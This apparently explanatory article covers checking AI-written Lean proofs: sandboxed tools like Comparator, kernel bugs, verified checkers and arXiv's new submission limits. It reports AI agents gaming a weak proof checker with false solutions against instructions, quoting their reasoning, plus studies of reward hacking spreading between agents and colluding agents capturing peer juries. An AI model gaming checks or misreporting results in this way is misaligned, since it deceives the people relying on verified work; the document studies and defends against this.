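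Most of the work of rechecking is computing. One group of inequalities in Hales's formal proof took 5,000 processor hours, which would cost a few hundred dollars at five cents an hour. Nobody appears to have published how long a full recheck of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes. Even if it took ten times as long as those inequalities, it would cost a few thousand dollars, far less than paying specialists to referee a proof of that length. But an archive that rechecked everything after each release in the table would have done so five times in eight weeks.

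New versions of Lean can also break valid proofs. The August 10 release changed a default setting, and some tactics may no longer be able to use lemmas that worked before. Someone then has to repair the source file so that Lean can build it. Archives can avoid much of this repair work by storing the finished proof terms, which a new kernel can check without running the tactics again. *ProofGate*, an audit of 635 proofs by the AI provers DeepSeek-Prover V2 and Kimina, instead checked each proof against the version of Mathlib that its prover had used. That avoids repairs, but keeping the old version of Lean along with the old library would also keep the bugs in that version of Lean.

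The DeepSeek case shows how easily that can happen. When Rute asked for volunteers to check the model's miniF2F solutions, Auguste Poiroux ran all of them through Lean 4.9.0 within half an hour and reported no problems. Five minutes later, Pietro Monticone pointed out a faulty solution. Poiroux had used the same version of Lean as DeepSeek, so Lean had not displayed the warning to him either.

A rejection by a newer kernel doesn't always mean that the proof is false, either. To protect the kernel from malicious input, the developers limited each number it computes to 128 megabytes and changed how it limits deeply nested calculations. A valid proof with an enormous computation could exceed either limit. Users can raise both, so the remedy is to rerun the proof with higher limits and call in an expert only if the kernel still rejects it.

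## How to check a formal proof from an untrusted source

Suppose a stranger sends a journal a formal proof of the twin prime conjecture. Opening it is risky, because a Lean file can run any program on the reader's computer while Lean processes it. The program could delete files, or change the reader's copy of Lean so that it accepts invalid proofs. The Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, wrote Comparator to make such submissions safe to check. It originally intended the tool for the AIMO competitions, in which AI systems solve mathematical problems for prize money.

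### How Comparator works

First, someone the journal trusts writes a challenge file. It states the conjecture, with `sorry` in place of a proof, and imports only libraries that the journal trusts. A settings file names the theorem and lists the axioms a proof may use, normally the three standard ones. The stranger's file must contain a theorem of the same name with a complete proof. Because the journal chose the statement, the stranger can't substitute an easier one. But the journal can still misstate the conjecture. If its statement subtracts natural numbers, as the faulty version of the twin prime conjecture does, Comparator will accept the easy proof.

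Comparator then builds both files in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. Unless it breaks out of the sandbox, code in the stranger's file can read the disk but can write only to the project's build folder and to device files. *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, gives a workaround for one known weakness in the sandbox program, which the developers expected Linux 7.1 to fix. It also tells users not to build the stranger's file outside the sandbox beforehand, because the code could replace the challenge with an easier one.

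Lean's compiled files aren't safe to open either. Lean loads them straight into memory, so a crafted file could attack the program that reads it. Comparator therefore has another sandboxed program export each build as plain text, listing every definition, theorem and proof term. The text contains no code to run, so metaprograms in the stranger's file can't run after this point. If they have already tampered with the export, the altered text still has to pass the remaining checks.

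Next, Comparator compares the two statements. It checks that every definition the challenge uses, directly or indirectly, is the same in the stranger's export. A proof that redefines "prime" or "+" fails this check, even if the theorem looks right. Definitions used only inside the proof don't have to match, because they can't change what the theorem means. Comparator also checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, which rules out any hidden `sorry`.

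Finally, the kernel checks the exported proof outside the sandbox, and the user can also check it with nanoda. This catches any invalid step unless every kernel used has a bug that lets the step through, as happened in the Collatz case.

Comparator also can't assess a definition that the challenge leaves for the prover to fill in. In the example in its documentation, the prover is asked whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false. The prover gives the hypothesis itself as the answer, and the proof passes.

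A proof can also pass Comparator without supporting the paper it comes with. Of the 290 papers in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard estimates in the Xena post that about 38 have code that doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the file proved more, and the file is in a folder of Comparator challenges that OpenAI supplied. If the prover writes the challenge, passing Comparator only confirms that the proof matches the prover's own statement.

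### Lighter checks

Comparator is the last in a series of checks that the Lean Language Reference recommends. SafeVerify, an unofficial tool by the forum member GasStationManager, is older and performs many of the same checks.

| Check | What it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in Lean's editor | an unfinished proof of the theorem itself | gaps in the lemmas it uses, extra axioms |
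| List of axioms | gaps and extra axioms anywhere in the proof | theorems that a metaprogram added without the kernel's approval |
| lean4checker | theorems that the kernel never approved | a changed statement, a crafted compiled file |
| SafeVerify | a changed statement | faults in imported files, harmful code that runs during the build |
| Comparator | all of these | a wrong challenge, an escape from the sandbox, a bug in every kernel used |

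After the DeepSeek case, Rute (2025) argued in *A better Lean checker* for an official tool of this kind. His example file redefined an ordinary symbol and still passed both lean4checker and a check of its listed axioms. Niels Voss added in the same discussion that a submitted file can modify the command that lists the axioms. The list can therefore help catch gaps in an honest author's proof, but a malicious author can falsify it.

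*SafeVerify* compares two compiled files, one with the trusted statement and one with the submission. It reruns the submission through the kernel, then compares the statements and checks the axioms. It doesn't recheck imported files, and users have to provide their own sandbox for the build. These are reasonable limits for a contest where each entry is one short file that imports only trusted libraries, but not for a stranger's project with thousands of files.

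None of the external tools can check a proof that relies on running compiled Lean code, because they have no access to Lean's compiler. Honest authors sometimes use compiled code for long calculations, and they would have to replace it with ordinary proof steps before submitting to a strict journal.

Comparator took time to catch on. In December 2025, Rute asked several people who were producing AI-written proofs whether they used it, and those who replied hadn't (Rute, 2025, *Does anyone use Comparator?*). Boris Alexeev, who was uploading AI-assisted solutions to Erdős problems, checked them by hand or with a script he called easily exploitable. The rule against building the solution first also put him off, because he worked on his files for a long time before finishing them. Rute thought that extracting a challenge file afterwards would still be worthwhile for honest users. James Hanson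 spent most of a day trying to run a one-line example and succeeded only after going back to an older version of Lean. By November 2026, Lean had its own command for running Comparator, so users no longer need to assemble the parts themselves.

Rute compared the design he wanted to Metamath Zero, a proof system by Mario Carneiro. In Metamath Zero, the axioms, definitions and theorem statements go in a specification file that people read, and the proofs go in a separate file for the computer. A small verifier checks the proofs against the specification. Metamath Zero had from the start the separation that Comparator adds to Lean, and its logic is much simpler than Lean's. But it has no equivalent of Lean's Mathlib library, and a journal that required Metamath Zero would have to ask most authors to translate their work.

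### What a second checker adds

Suppose one checker accepts a given false proof with probability q₁ and another with probability q₂. If they fail independently, both accept it with probability q₁·q₂. For example, if q₁ and q₂ are each one in a thousand, the probability that both checkers accept the proof is one in a million.

That calculation applies to an honest prover, whose mistakes are unrelated to the checkers' faults. An attacker can run both checkers privately and submit only a proof that gets past them. With a million different attempts at these odds, the chance that at least one gets past both is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. An attacker who reads the checkers' source code should need far fewer attempts. The checkers may also share faults. If the second is a translation of the first and shares a fifth of its bugs, a flawed proof that gets past the first has at least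 a one in five chance of getting past both, so the overall risk is about one in 5,000 instead of one in a million.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for Lean checkers, helps with both problems. It had five checkers in February 2026 and now has 36, written in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and TeX. It runs each on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones, and ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept. Eleven checkers, including two versions of the official kernel, get every test right. A journal shouldn't simply count how many checkers approve a submission, because nine accept at least one invalid proof, and some are the same program compiled in two ways, which gives little extra protection.

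One of the tests is a false proof from the bug hunt of August 2026. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, at least four versions of the official kernel accepted it because of a fault in how the kernel stored earlier comparisons. Nanoda and lean4lean rejected it. The developers replaced the faulty storage, and the test would now reveal the bug if anyone reintroduced it.

A journal could make an attacker's search harder by not announcing which checkers it will use. Suppose three of twelve good checkers wrongly accept a false proof. An attacker who knows that the journal uses exactly those three can get the proof through. If the journal picks three of the twelve at random, the chance that all three accept the proof is 1 in 220. Even one rejection should prompt a person to investigate, but it shouldn't be treated as final, because checkers also reject valid proofs. Lean4lean,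 for example, wrongly rejects seven of the Arena's valid tests.

The Arena also has 30 corner cases where either answer is acceptable. Some of the disagreement between checkers comes from the kernel's rules for deciding whether two expressions are the same. The kernel could accept that A equals B and that B equals C, but not that A equals C, so the result could depend on which comparison a checker made. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians on December 3, reported with some hesitation that the latest test version of Lean had removed this problem. If so, a disagreement between two checkers should become stronger evidence that one of them has a bug.

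The most independent check is to verify the proof in a different proof assistant. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* recounts that someone confirmed the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in Isabelle within a day of its announcement. A bug in Lean could not have affected that result. But the counterexample was a single explicit formula, and translating millions of lines of Lean into another system would be harder.

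### Proving that a checker is correct

Tests can show that a checker handles known tricks, but only a proof can rule out programming errors nobody has thought of. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO began trying to rule out such errors in July 2026. He first tried to make a checker justify each step in set theory as it ran (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). If it simplified one expression to another, for example, it also had to prove that both stood for the same set. The extra work made the checker too slow, so he abandoned the attempt.

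Breitner's next checker, con-leche, comes with a proof, covering the whole program, that anything it accepts has a model in set theory. This means that each type can be read as a set and each object of that type as a member of the set. A contradiction corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one. Claude wrote both the program and its correctness proof under Breitner's supervision. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche needs about 30% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel and can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

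The correctness proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency. The official kernel checked the proof, which is slightly circular, since people were worried about that kernel. But a kernel bug would matter only if the correctness proof happened to depend on it.

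A correct program can still give a wrong answer if the compiler that translates it for the computer has a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and then to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Con-ron uses a different compiler and different supporting software, so to pass both checkers, a false proof would have to exploit faults in both sets of software. De Moura considers this very unlikely.

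Lean4lean is the older attempt, and its correctness proof was still unfinished in October. Its code closely follows the official kernel's. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that this makes it a weaker independent check, but the similarity also means that its correctness proof would reveal more about the official kernel than con-leche's does. De Moura expected the proof within a few months. By December 3, Breitner had heard rumours that AI had completed the missing theory, but nobody had published it.

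Since October, Lean users have been able to use one command, `lake check --paranoid`, to run the official kernel and four others, including all three of these. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if something corrupts its memory, instead of risking a wrong answer. The main practical weakness of the new checkers is that they don't yet support everything in Lean. Con-leche gives no wrong answers on the Arena's 247 tests, but it declines nine of them. Declining a proof doesn't help an attacker, because a journal can treat the proof as not yet accepted, but an honest author may have to wait for an update.

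### Checking millions of lines

In 2025, Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, objected to Rute's proposal because he thought rechecking everything would be too slow for training AI systems or marking exercises automatically, though it would suit an important result. Faster checkers have since weakened this objection. Three very large proofs show how much computing a full check takes.

Anthropic reports that its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains 29,511 theorems, uses only the three standard axioms and passed both Comparator and nanoda. About 2.5 million of the 13 million lines are program-generated boilerplate. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the proof. He put the files in a sandbox on his own computer, which soon ran out of memory, and he told the company that he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the proof compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores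 and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the build succeeded. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also ran the standard checks. The theorem's statement is one line about whole numbers, so almost all the difficulty was in running the software.

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis had a more public check. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out, Alpöge released no paper on November 20, only a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. Referees therefore had almost no prose to read. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published a log of the checks that he ran at MIT that day:

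- All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the main theorems used only the three standard axioms.
- The Mathlib files were identical, byte for byte, to the official copies.
- Nanoda accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes, using 80 processor threads.
- Con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes on 64 threads, and a separate mode confirmed that the statements matched the challenge.
- Lean4lean accepted every file, although five had to be rerun with a higher limit on the number of steps.

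The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean couldn't check the proof because they didn't support one of its types. Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche that did. Comparator and the official kernel's check of the export were still running when he last updated the log that evening.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof as correct. By then Comparator had also confirmed the statement, and the official kernel, con-ron and several other checkers had accepted the export. Sutherland had run these checks with Claude Code, and Claude had also helped write the proof and con-leche, so a suspicious reader might not want to rely on the log of those checks alone. But dozens of people had compiled the files themselves and obtained the same export, and other checkers in the test had nothing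 to do with Claude.

Nanoda's run took about 37 processor hours and con-leche's about three and a half. At five cents per processor hour, Nanoda's run would cost about $2 and con-leche's about 20 cents. Anyone can repeat the check from the exported text without compiling Alpöge's files or running any code they contain. The text takes up 62 gigabytes, though, and Comparator needs about 100 gigabytes of memory to process it.

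Nobody appears to have published a comparable log for OpenAI's 230,000-line proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations. The Lean Kernel Arena includes a test called "navier-stokes-euler", which matches the name of OpenAI's repository, but the Arena doesn't list which release it came from. Of the 36 checkers, 27 accept the test, including the official kernel, nanoda and con-leche. Lean4lean rejects it, which the Arena counts as a mistake, and the other eight decline or run out of time.

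Much larger projects will need new methods. De Moura mentions one repository with over 50 million lines and proposals for libraries with more than a billion. At the Riemann proof's rate of about 3.6 kilobytes of exported text per line, a billion lines would produce about 3.6 terabytes. The Lean FRO is working on a more compact format and on a way for outside checkers to recheck only what has changed.

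### What people still had to read

Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which specialists in Lean and number theory had examined. The definition states that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. A mathematician can compare this definition with a textbook in a few minutes.

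The release also contains its own statements and proof of a similar theorem for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through all the statements, about twenty lines in total, and tests what would happen without each condition. In two of them, changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" would make the theorem false, because the functions have zeros on the boundary. Lean would have caught that mistake, but not a condition so strict that it excludes zeros the theorem should cover.

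The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, left far more to read. The company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of it in October 2026. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of definitions behind the statement, many of them in an AI-written library. He had met nobody who claimed to have checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence that no group was left off the list, because an omission would make the theorem false. It is weaker evidence that the definitions aren't too loose, because a list that includes too much is easier to prove complete.

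A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. If someone announced a formal proof, proof-checking software might verify it in an hour, but specialists would need much longer to check the definitions.

### A bet on the next false proof

In September 2026, two people who work on formal verification bet $256 on whether experts would quickly spot a flawed proof that had passed Comparator. Max, who has about eight years' experience in the field, predicts that within a year someone will publish a flawed AI-written Lean proof of a significant result. For Max to win, the proof must pass Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss it but take at least 48 hours to discover the flaw. Either a soundness bug or a subtly wrong statement would count. Thomas, the programmer at the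 Mathlib Initiative, bets against this. The loser will give the money to a charity the winner chooses.

Max argues that AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on formal proofs, and that such training consistently produces models that cheat. He expects models to become capable enough to hide the cheating from human reviewers. His experience in computer security makes him doubt that anyone can list every possible attack. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program alters data it has no permission to change by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. Max can imagine an innocent-looking tactic with a similar side effect.

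Thomas also expects more soundness bugs, and some AI systems to exploit them. But once a proof has passed Comparator, the attacker can influence reviewers only through the exported text. Experts can load that text into a fresh copy of Lean and write their own programs to inspect it in different ways. Thomas also thinks Lean has a limited number of places to hide a trick, and that its maintainers collectively understand nearly all of them. He admits he has thought less about wrong statements in the trusted file.

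That omission is probably Max's best chance. Con-leche and con-ron have made it much harder to get a soundness bug past a careful reviewer since the bet began. But no checker can verify that 5,600 lines of definitions mean what they should, and two experts could easily spend more than 48 hours on them. However, a false proof that fooled everyone for the whole year would not count, because Max can win only if someone finds the flaw.

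The bet runs until September 2027, and as of early December 2026 no proof appears to have met its terms. The false Collatz proof came too early to count. The Riemann proof passed Comparator and far more than two experts examined it, but they found it correct. Breitner wrote on December 3 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. The DeepSeek proofs are close to a counterexample, but Comparator would have rejected them.

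## How false proofs spread among 100 AI agents

Breitner remarked that no AI agent had yet tried to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked, but agents have cheated a simpler proof checker, against their instructions. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind reported this in September 2026 in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which describes an experiment on how 100 agents would collaborate on mathematics. One agent found a weakness in the checker, and 27 minutes later the group had submitted false solutions to every problem it had not already solved.

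### A conference of 100 agents

According to tbreak, a technology news site, all the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had the same core instructions, except that each had a randomly chosen mathematical speciality. The instructions described them as peers at a scientific conference. The agents had 71 problems from the Formal Conjectures collection, ranging from easy exercises and classical theorems to open questions. One open question was whether a square larger than 1 ever divides a Fermat number (3, 5, 17, 257, 65537 and so on).

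Each agent worked in its own isolated environment but could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library. A program checked every submission. When it accepted one, it locked the problem so that nobody else could get credit for it. It also copied the file into the library without any person or agent reviewing it first.

The instructions required proofs to be "mathematically genuine" and warned that the organizers would detect any attempt to get round the checker and give it "zero credit". This was a bluff, since only the checker enforced the rule, as The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* points out, and the checker was quick and lightweight. Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for untrusted proofs, would probably have rejected the false solutions. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often false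 proofs get past the best checkers, but much better evidence of what can happen once one is accepted.

### Twenty-seven minutes

The run began at 11:18 UTC. By 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems, or one about every 92 seconds. Then an agent called prover-theta, which had got stuck, discovered the weakness and recorded it in its notes as a breakthrough to keep for future runs. Over the next 27 minutes, agents submitted false solutions to the other 34 problems, one about every 48 seconds. By 12:43 every problem had an accepted solution, and 48% of those solutions were false.

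Other agents copied Prover-theta's method without needing to be persuaded. They were already reading the library for useful techniques, as the researchers had intended. The library listed only accepted work, so a solution's presence there showed that its method had succeeded. The agents found the false solutions, worked out why the checker had accepted them, and saved the method in their own reference files. According to the paper, as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, the method later spread through private messages too.

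The agents copied a way of producing false solutions. A copied trick leaves no citation, so someone has to recheck everything accepted since it first appeared, whereas people can trace a false lemma through the papers that cite it. Rechecking formal proofs takes little effort once the checker is fixed. If the trick were a persuasive way to skip a hard step in prose, experts would have to reread every paper.

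### Who cheated and who objected

Nine agents used the weakness without hesitation, and another five used it after first refusing. Twenty-four refused and objected in some way. The other 62 never noticed it and kept working on hard problems until the problems disappeared. Fourteen of the 100 agents therefore cheated, which is 37% of the 38 that knew they could. We don't know how the other 62 would have behaved if they had noticed.

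All 100 agents were copies of one model, so the differences between them must have come from their assigned specialities, what they happened to read, and chance. The five that changed their minds left some record of why. One, prover-mu, at first treated the "zero credit" warning as a reason not to cheat. After other agents' false solutions had been accepted, it wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Another, prover-nu, tried to beat the cheating agents "with math alone", but gave up after losing problems to them. False solutions took a fraction of the effort of honest proofs, and one could lock a problem when an honest agent was most of the way through a proof. Seeing the supply of problems run down, one agent wrote, "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!"

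Among the agents that objected, Prover-beta audited the library and told three other agents that they had been "swindled". It also filed reports demanding disqualifications and wrote in its research journal that it would prove nothing more until the organizers restored integrity. Prover-rho confirmed the weakness on a private test file, reported it without exploiting it, posted a public warning and quit. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed repairs to the checker.

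Prover-phi asked the organizers to strip the cheats of credit and reopen the problems. It also suspected that the organizers had planted the open problems to test the agents' honesty. That seems to have been wrong, since the researchers had set out to study collaboration, but the suspicion makes the 24% harder to interpret. An agent may behave better if it believes someone is testing it.

None of these objections stopped the spread. The agents sent their reports to a feedback address they thought went directly to the organizers, but nobody read it until the run was over. They also had no way to formally dispute a solution, remove it from the library or penalize whoever submitted it, so the false solutions stayed in the library, marked as accepted. Prover-rho issued a public warning too late, when by its own account cheats had already solved all the problems. Paglieri and colleagues call this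 "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity", meaning that the agents could recognize wrongdoing but lacked the means to act on it.

A human expert reading the reports as they arrived could have stopped the run, but only by acting within minutes. The Next Web and tbreak report that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. But the times and percentages come from a single run, and agents running on a different model might have divided differently.

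### Giving the agents a way to punish cheats

Paglieri and colleagues argue against just repairing the checker, because agents looking for weaknesses have the advantage of speed and persistence. They treat the library as a commons, a resource that many share and any can spoil, and draw on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage such resources. Their proposals include penalties that grow with repeated offences, a procedure for settling disputes, and a say for the agents in making the rules.

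This seems too pessimistic about checkers, at least in mathematics. A stronger checker would probably have kept all 34 false solutions out of the library, so the agents would have had to look only for errors that no checker can catch, such as misformalizations.

Google DeepMind tested the idea in a second paper, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, posted on December 4. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) reports that the experiment again used 100 agents and 71 formal conjectures, in more than 200 simulations under 37 sets of conditions. Most of the agents ran on newer models, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Argon. When the agents had no means of enforcement, 44% to 50% of the proofs were false, close to the 48% in the first experiment. When they could retract proofs and expel offenders, they did so without having been told to monitor each other.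 They retracted every false proof and expelled every agent responsible, without punishing any honest ones.

The arrangement broke down when about half the agents were dishonest and worked together, because they could take over the juries that decided on penalties and use them to expel honest agents. Suppose a jury has five members picked at random, and dishonest agents always vote together. They would have a majority on about one jury in 45 if they made up 14% of all agents, but on half of juries if they made up 50%. Each honest agent they expelled would raise their chance of a majority on the next jury. Independent juries, and juries of agents appointed as police, resisted takeover better.

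An attacker who can register any number of agents could easily control half of them, so a public archive couldn't safely let its users' AI agents vote on which proofs to keep. The juries in these simulations may also have had an easy job. In the first experiment, prover-beta could tell from an audit that the false solutions contained no mathematics, but a jury that can't find the hidden flaw in a prose proof has no grounds to retract it.

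### What an accepted cheat does to other agents

Rules without enforcement don't always fail this badly. *OPAL* (2026) had AI agents rewrite existing Lean proofs so that they would take fewer resources to process. With every check enforced, all 26 accepted results were valid. With no checks, 27 results were accepted, 13 of which the full set of checks would have rejected. When the rules were only advisory, it would have rejected 2 of the 27 accepted results. The DeepMind agents also had a rule with little enforcement, but they could see other agents break it and succeed.

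*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how much difference that makes, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The tasks were programming problems, not proofs. In each, one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. An agent could cheat by writing code that gave that answer, but the instructions told agents not to write code specially for the tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. In most of the experiments, agents could read a shared record of what their teammates had submitted.

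| What the shared record contained | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| only honest work | 4% |
| a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| a cheat with no label | 64% |
| an accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| an accepted cheat | 96% |

These figures come from separate experiments on one model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the difference between 64% and 68% means little. The larger differences suggest that agents treated the acceptance of a cheat as permission to use it, and some cited that acceptance in their written reasoning. The record also gave them working code, which would explain why a third of the agents cheated even after a reviewer had rejected the cheat. The DeepMind library provided both a method and evidence that the checker would accept it.

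Vaid also suggests that the whistleblowers achieved so little because warnings were less effective when the record listed a cheat as accepted. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat about an unlabeled cheat, 20% of the agents who saw both the cheat and the warning went on to cheat. When the record listed the same cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. The warning's location also mattered, since a note that an honest agent left in the record itself, above its own code, made almost no difference.

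Vaid built networks of 256 agents to test how far a single cheat could spread. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and nothing was labelled "accepted". The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% if honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a planted cheat doesn't always spread.

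Models also differ widely. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. DeepMind's 14% figure is therefore best read as a result for Gemini 3.1 Pro under strong competitive pressure, not as a typical rate for AI agents.

Vaid suggests testing whether deleting a cheat as soon as someone finds it stops the copying. Showing agents less of each other's work would have slowed the spread of cheats, but it would also have made them harder to catch, because the DeepMind whistleblowers discovered the false solutions through a library that was open to everyone.

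### How this compares with human mathematicians

People also build on results before anyone has fully checked them, as in the 62-page paper from OpenAI's October release. They take publication as a sign that a result is correct, much as the agents took acceptance into the library. The whistleblowing agents were more outspoken than the specialists who quietly avoided Kapranov and Voevodsky's false theorem, but in both cases the false result stayed in the public record as established.

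Human mathematicians would find it harder to copy the agents' trick on this scale. A mathematician normally has to understand a technique to borrow it from a paper, and anyone who understood one of the false solutions would have seen that it was worthless. A mathematician who cheated anyway would also risk a reputation built over years. The agents had no careers to lose, and nobody imposed the only penalty they had heard of.

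Mathematicians compete to be first, and the experiment created an extreme version of that competition by locking each problem for the rest of the run once a solution was accepted. A journal, by contrast, can withdraw credit for a false proof years later, so a human cheat has to worry about being caught long after publication.

The comparison fits better as AI agents do more of the reading. They can search an archive for methods that have worked before and reuse them within minutes, as the DeepMind agents did. Archives will also face pressure to accept work automatically, since people can't keep up with the submissions. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) names validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest of the urgent questions that AI agents in science raise for policymakers and funders.

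Accepting a false proof can also stop honest work. The 62 agents that never noticed the cheating lost the problems they were working on, including some that were still open in mathematics. If the keeper of a list of conjectures marked one as solved because of a false proof, people would have less reason to work on it, and someone who later found a correct proof might not bother to publish it. The keeper could at least reopen the problem after a complaint, as prover-phi asked the organizers to do.

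## Submission rules that limit what experts must read

An archive or journal can also require authors to do more of the checking before anyone reads a submission. Such rules can restore some of the effort that AI has removed from writing a paper. The best rules are much easier to meet with a correct proof than with a flawed one. A limit on the number of papers restricts authors equally, whether their proofs are correct or flawed. A requirement for a formal proof adds some work for an honest author, but is nearly impossible to meet with a false theorem.

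The table compares how five rules would likely affect an amateur who honestly believes in a proof, someone who releases AI-written proofs in bulk without much checking, and an attacker who controls many accounts.

| Rule | Honest amateur | Careless bulk producer | Attacker with many accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two papers a month | little effect | slower, unless colleagues take turns submitting | needs more accounts |
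| Endorsement by an established author | may have nobody to ask | usually knows someone | must deceive or recruit endorsers |
| Ban for unchecked AI text | at risk after trusting a model's references | likely to break the rule | can remove the obvious signs first |
| Formal proof of a statement the journal chose | can comply if AI can formalize the argument | must finish the work before submitting | needs a fault in the statement or the checker |
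| Refundable deposit | may not be able to afford it | pays for each failure | pays for each flaw that a referee finds |

### arXiv's cap

Most mathematicians post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before a journal reviews them. Volunteer moderators check that a paper is a suitable piece of research, but they don't referee it. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each person to two new submissions per calendar month, with no more than three active at a time. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that people could only write papers so fast, so moderators only had to restrain the few who submitted well above the practical limit. AI has removed that limit. The cap is a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

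arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The papers from September 2026 also led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or about two for every nine papers. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small proportion of authors send in many low-quality papers and use up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. Good papers can then wait for days or weeks. arXiv complains of papers with very little in them, of single studies split into several papers, and of dense AI-written text.

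These counts cover every subject and don't measure how many papers contain errors. Much of the growth was in research on AI, where submissions rose more than sixfold in two years. Mathematics journals do not appear to have published counts of the AI-written papers they receive.

Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, which had the same number of weekdays. Growth had averaged nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is too short to judge the cap, and submissions might have risen faster without it. But a limit per person can't stop the total from rising if more people submit.

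The limit is also easy to get around, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. At two a month, one person would need 30 years to submit the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, but 361 people could do it in a month. arXiv could prevent this by counting a paper against all its authors, but then a prolific supervisor could use up a student's allowance for the month.

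An attacker would need 9,500 accounts to post the 19,000 flawed papers of the earlier example in a month under the cap. Endorsement is a bigger obstacle. Until January 2026, a new author needed only an academic email address, but now an existing arXiv author has to endorse them. If a batch of papers turned out to be bad, arXiv could look at who had endorsed the accounts. An amateur with no academic contacts also has to find an endorser, even for a single paper.

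arXiv also restricts revisions, to one a week after a paper's fifth version. This would eventually slow down someone who answered every objection with a new draft, though the first five versions could still appear in quick succession.

The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the amount of science people can publish to the time moderators have, when AI now lets a researcher get from a question to a result in days. This objection is weaker in mathematics, where people already produce proofs faster than specialists can read them, and an author with five related results can put them in one paper. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, which is harsh on an author whose work a moderator has misjudged, but this is the only part of the cap that penalises careless authors more than careful ones.

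### Bans for careless use of AI

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", according to arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson (CERN Courier, 2026). Such evidence includes references to papers that don't exist and notes left behind by the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity specialists approved of the ban but warned that it might be impossible to enforce at scale.

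The high threshold protects honest authors from false accusations, but it also means the ban mostly catches people who didn't read their own papers. Some First Proof solutions cited real papers that didn't support the claim, and a citation like that could be an honest mistake. A computer can check whether every cited paper exists, so an attacker would run that check before submitting. The ban doesn't apply to a false lemma in a tidy paper with accurate references.

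arXiv went further with review articles and position papers in computer science, which authors can now post only after peer review. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that arXiv may do the same in other fields if they receive similar waves of AI-written submissions. For ordinary research papers this would remove much of the reason for having arXiv, since people use it to share results before the long wait for a referee.

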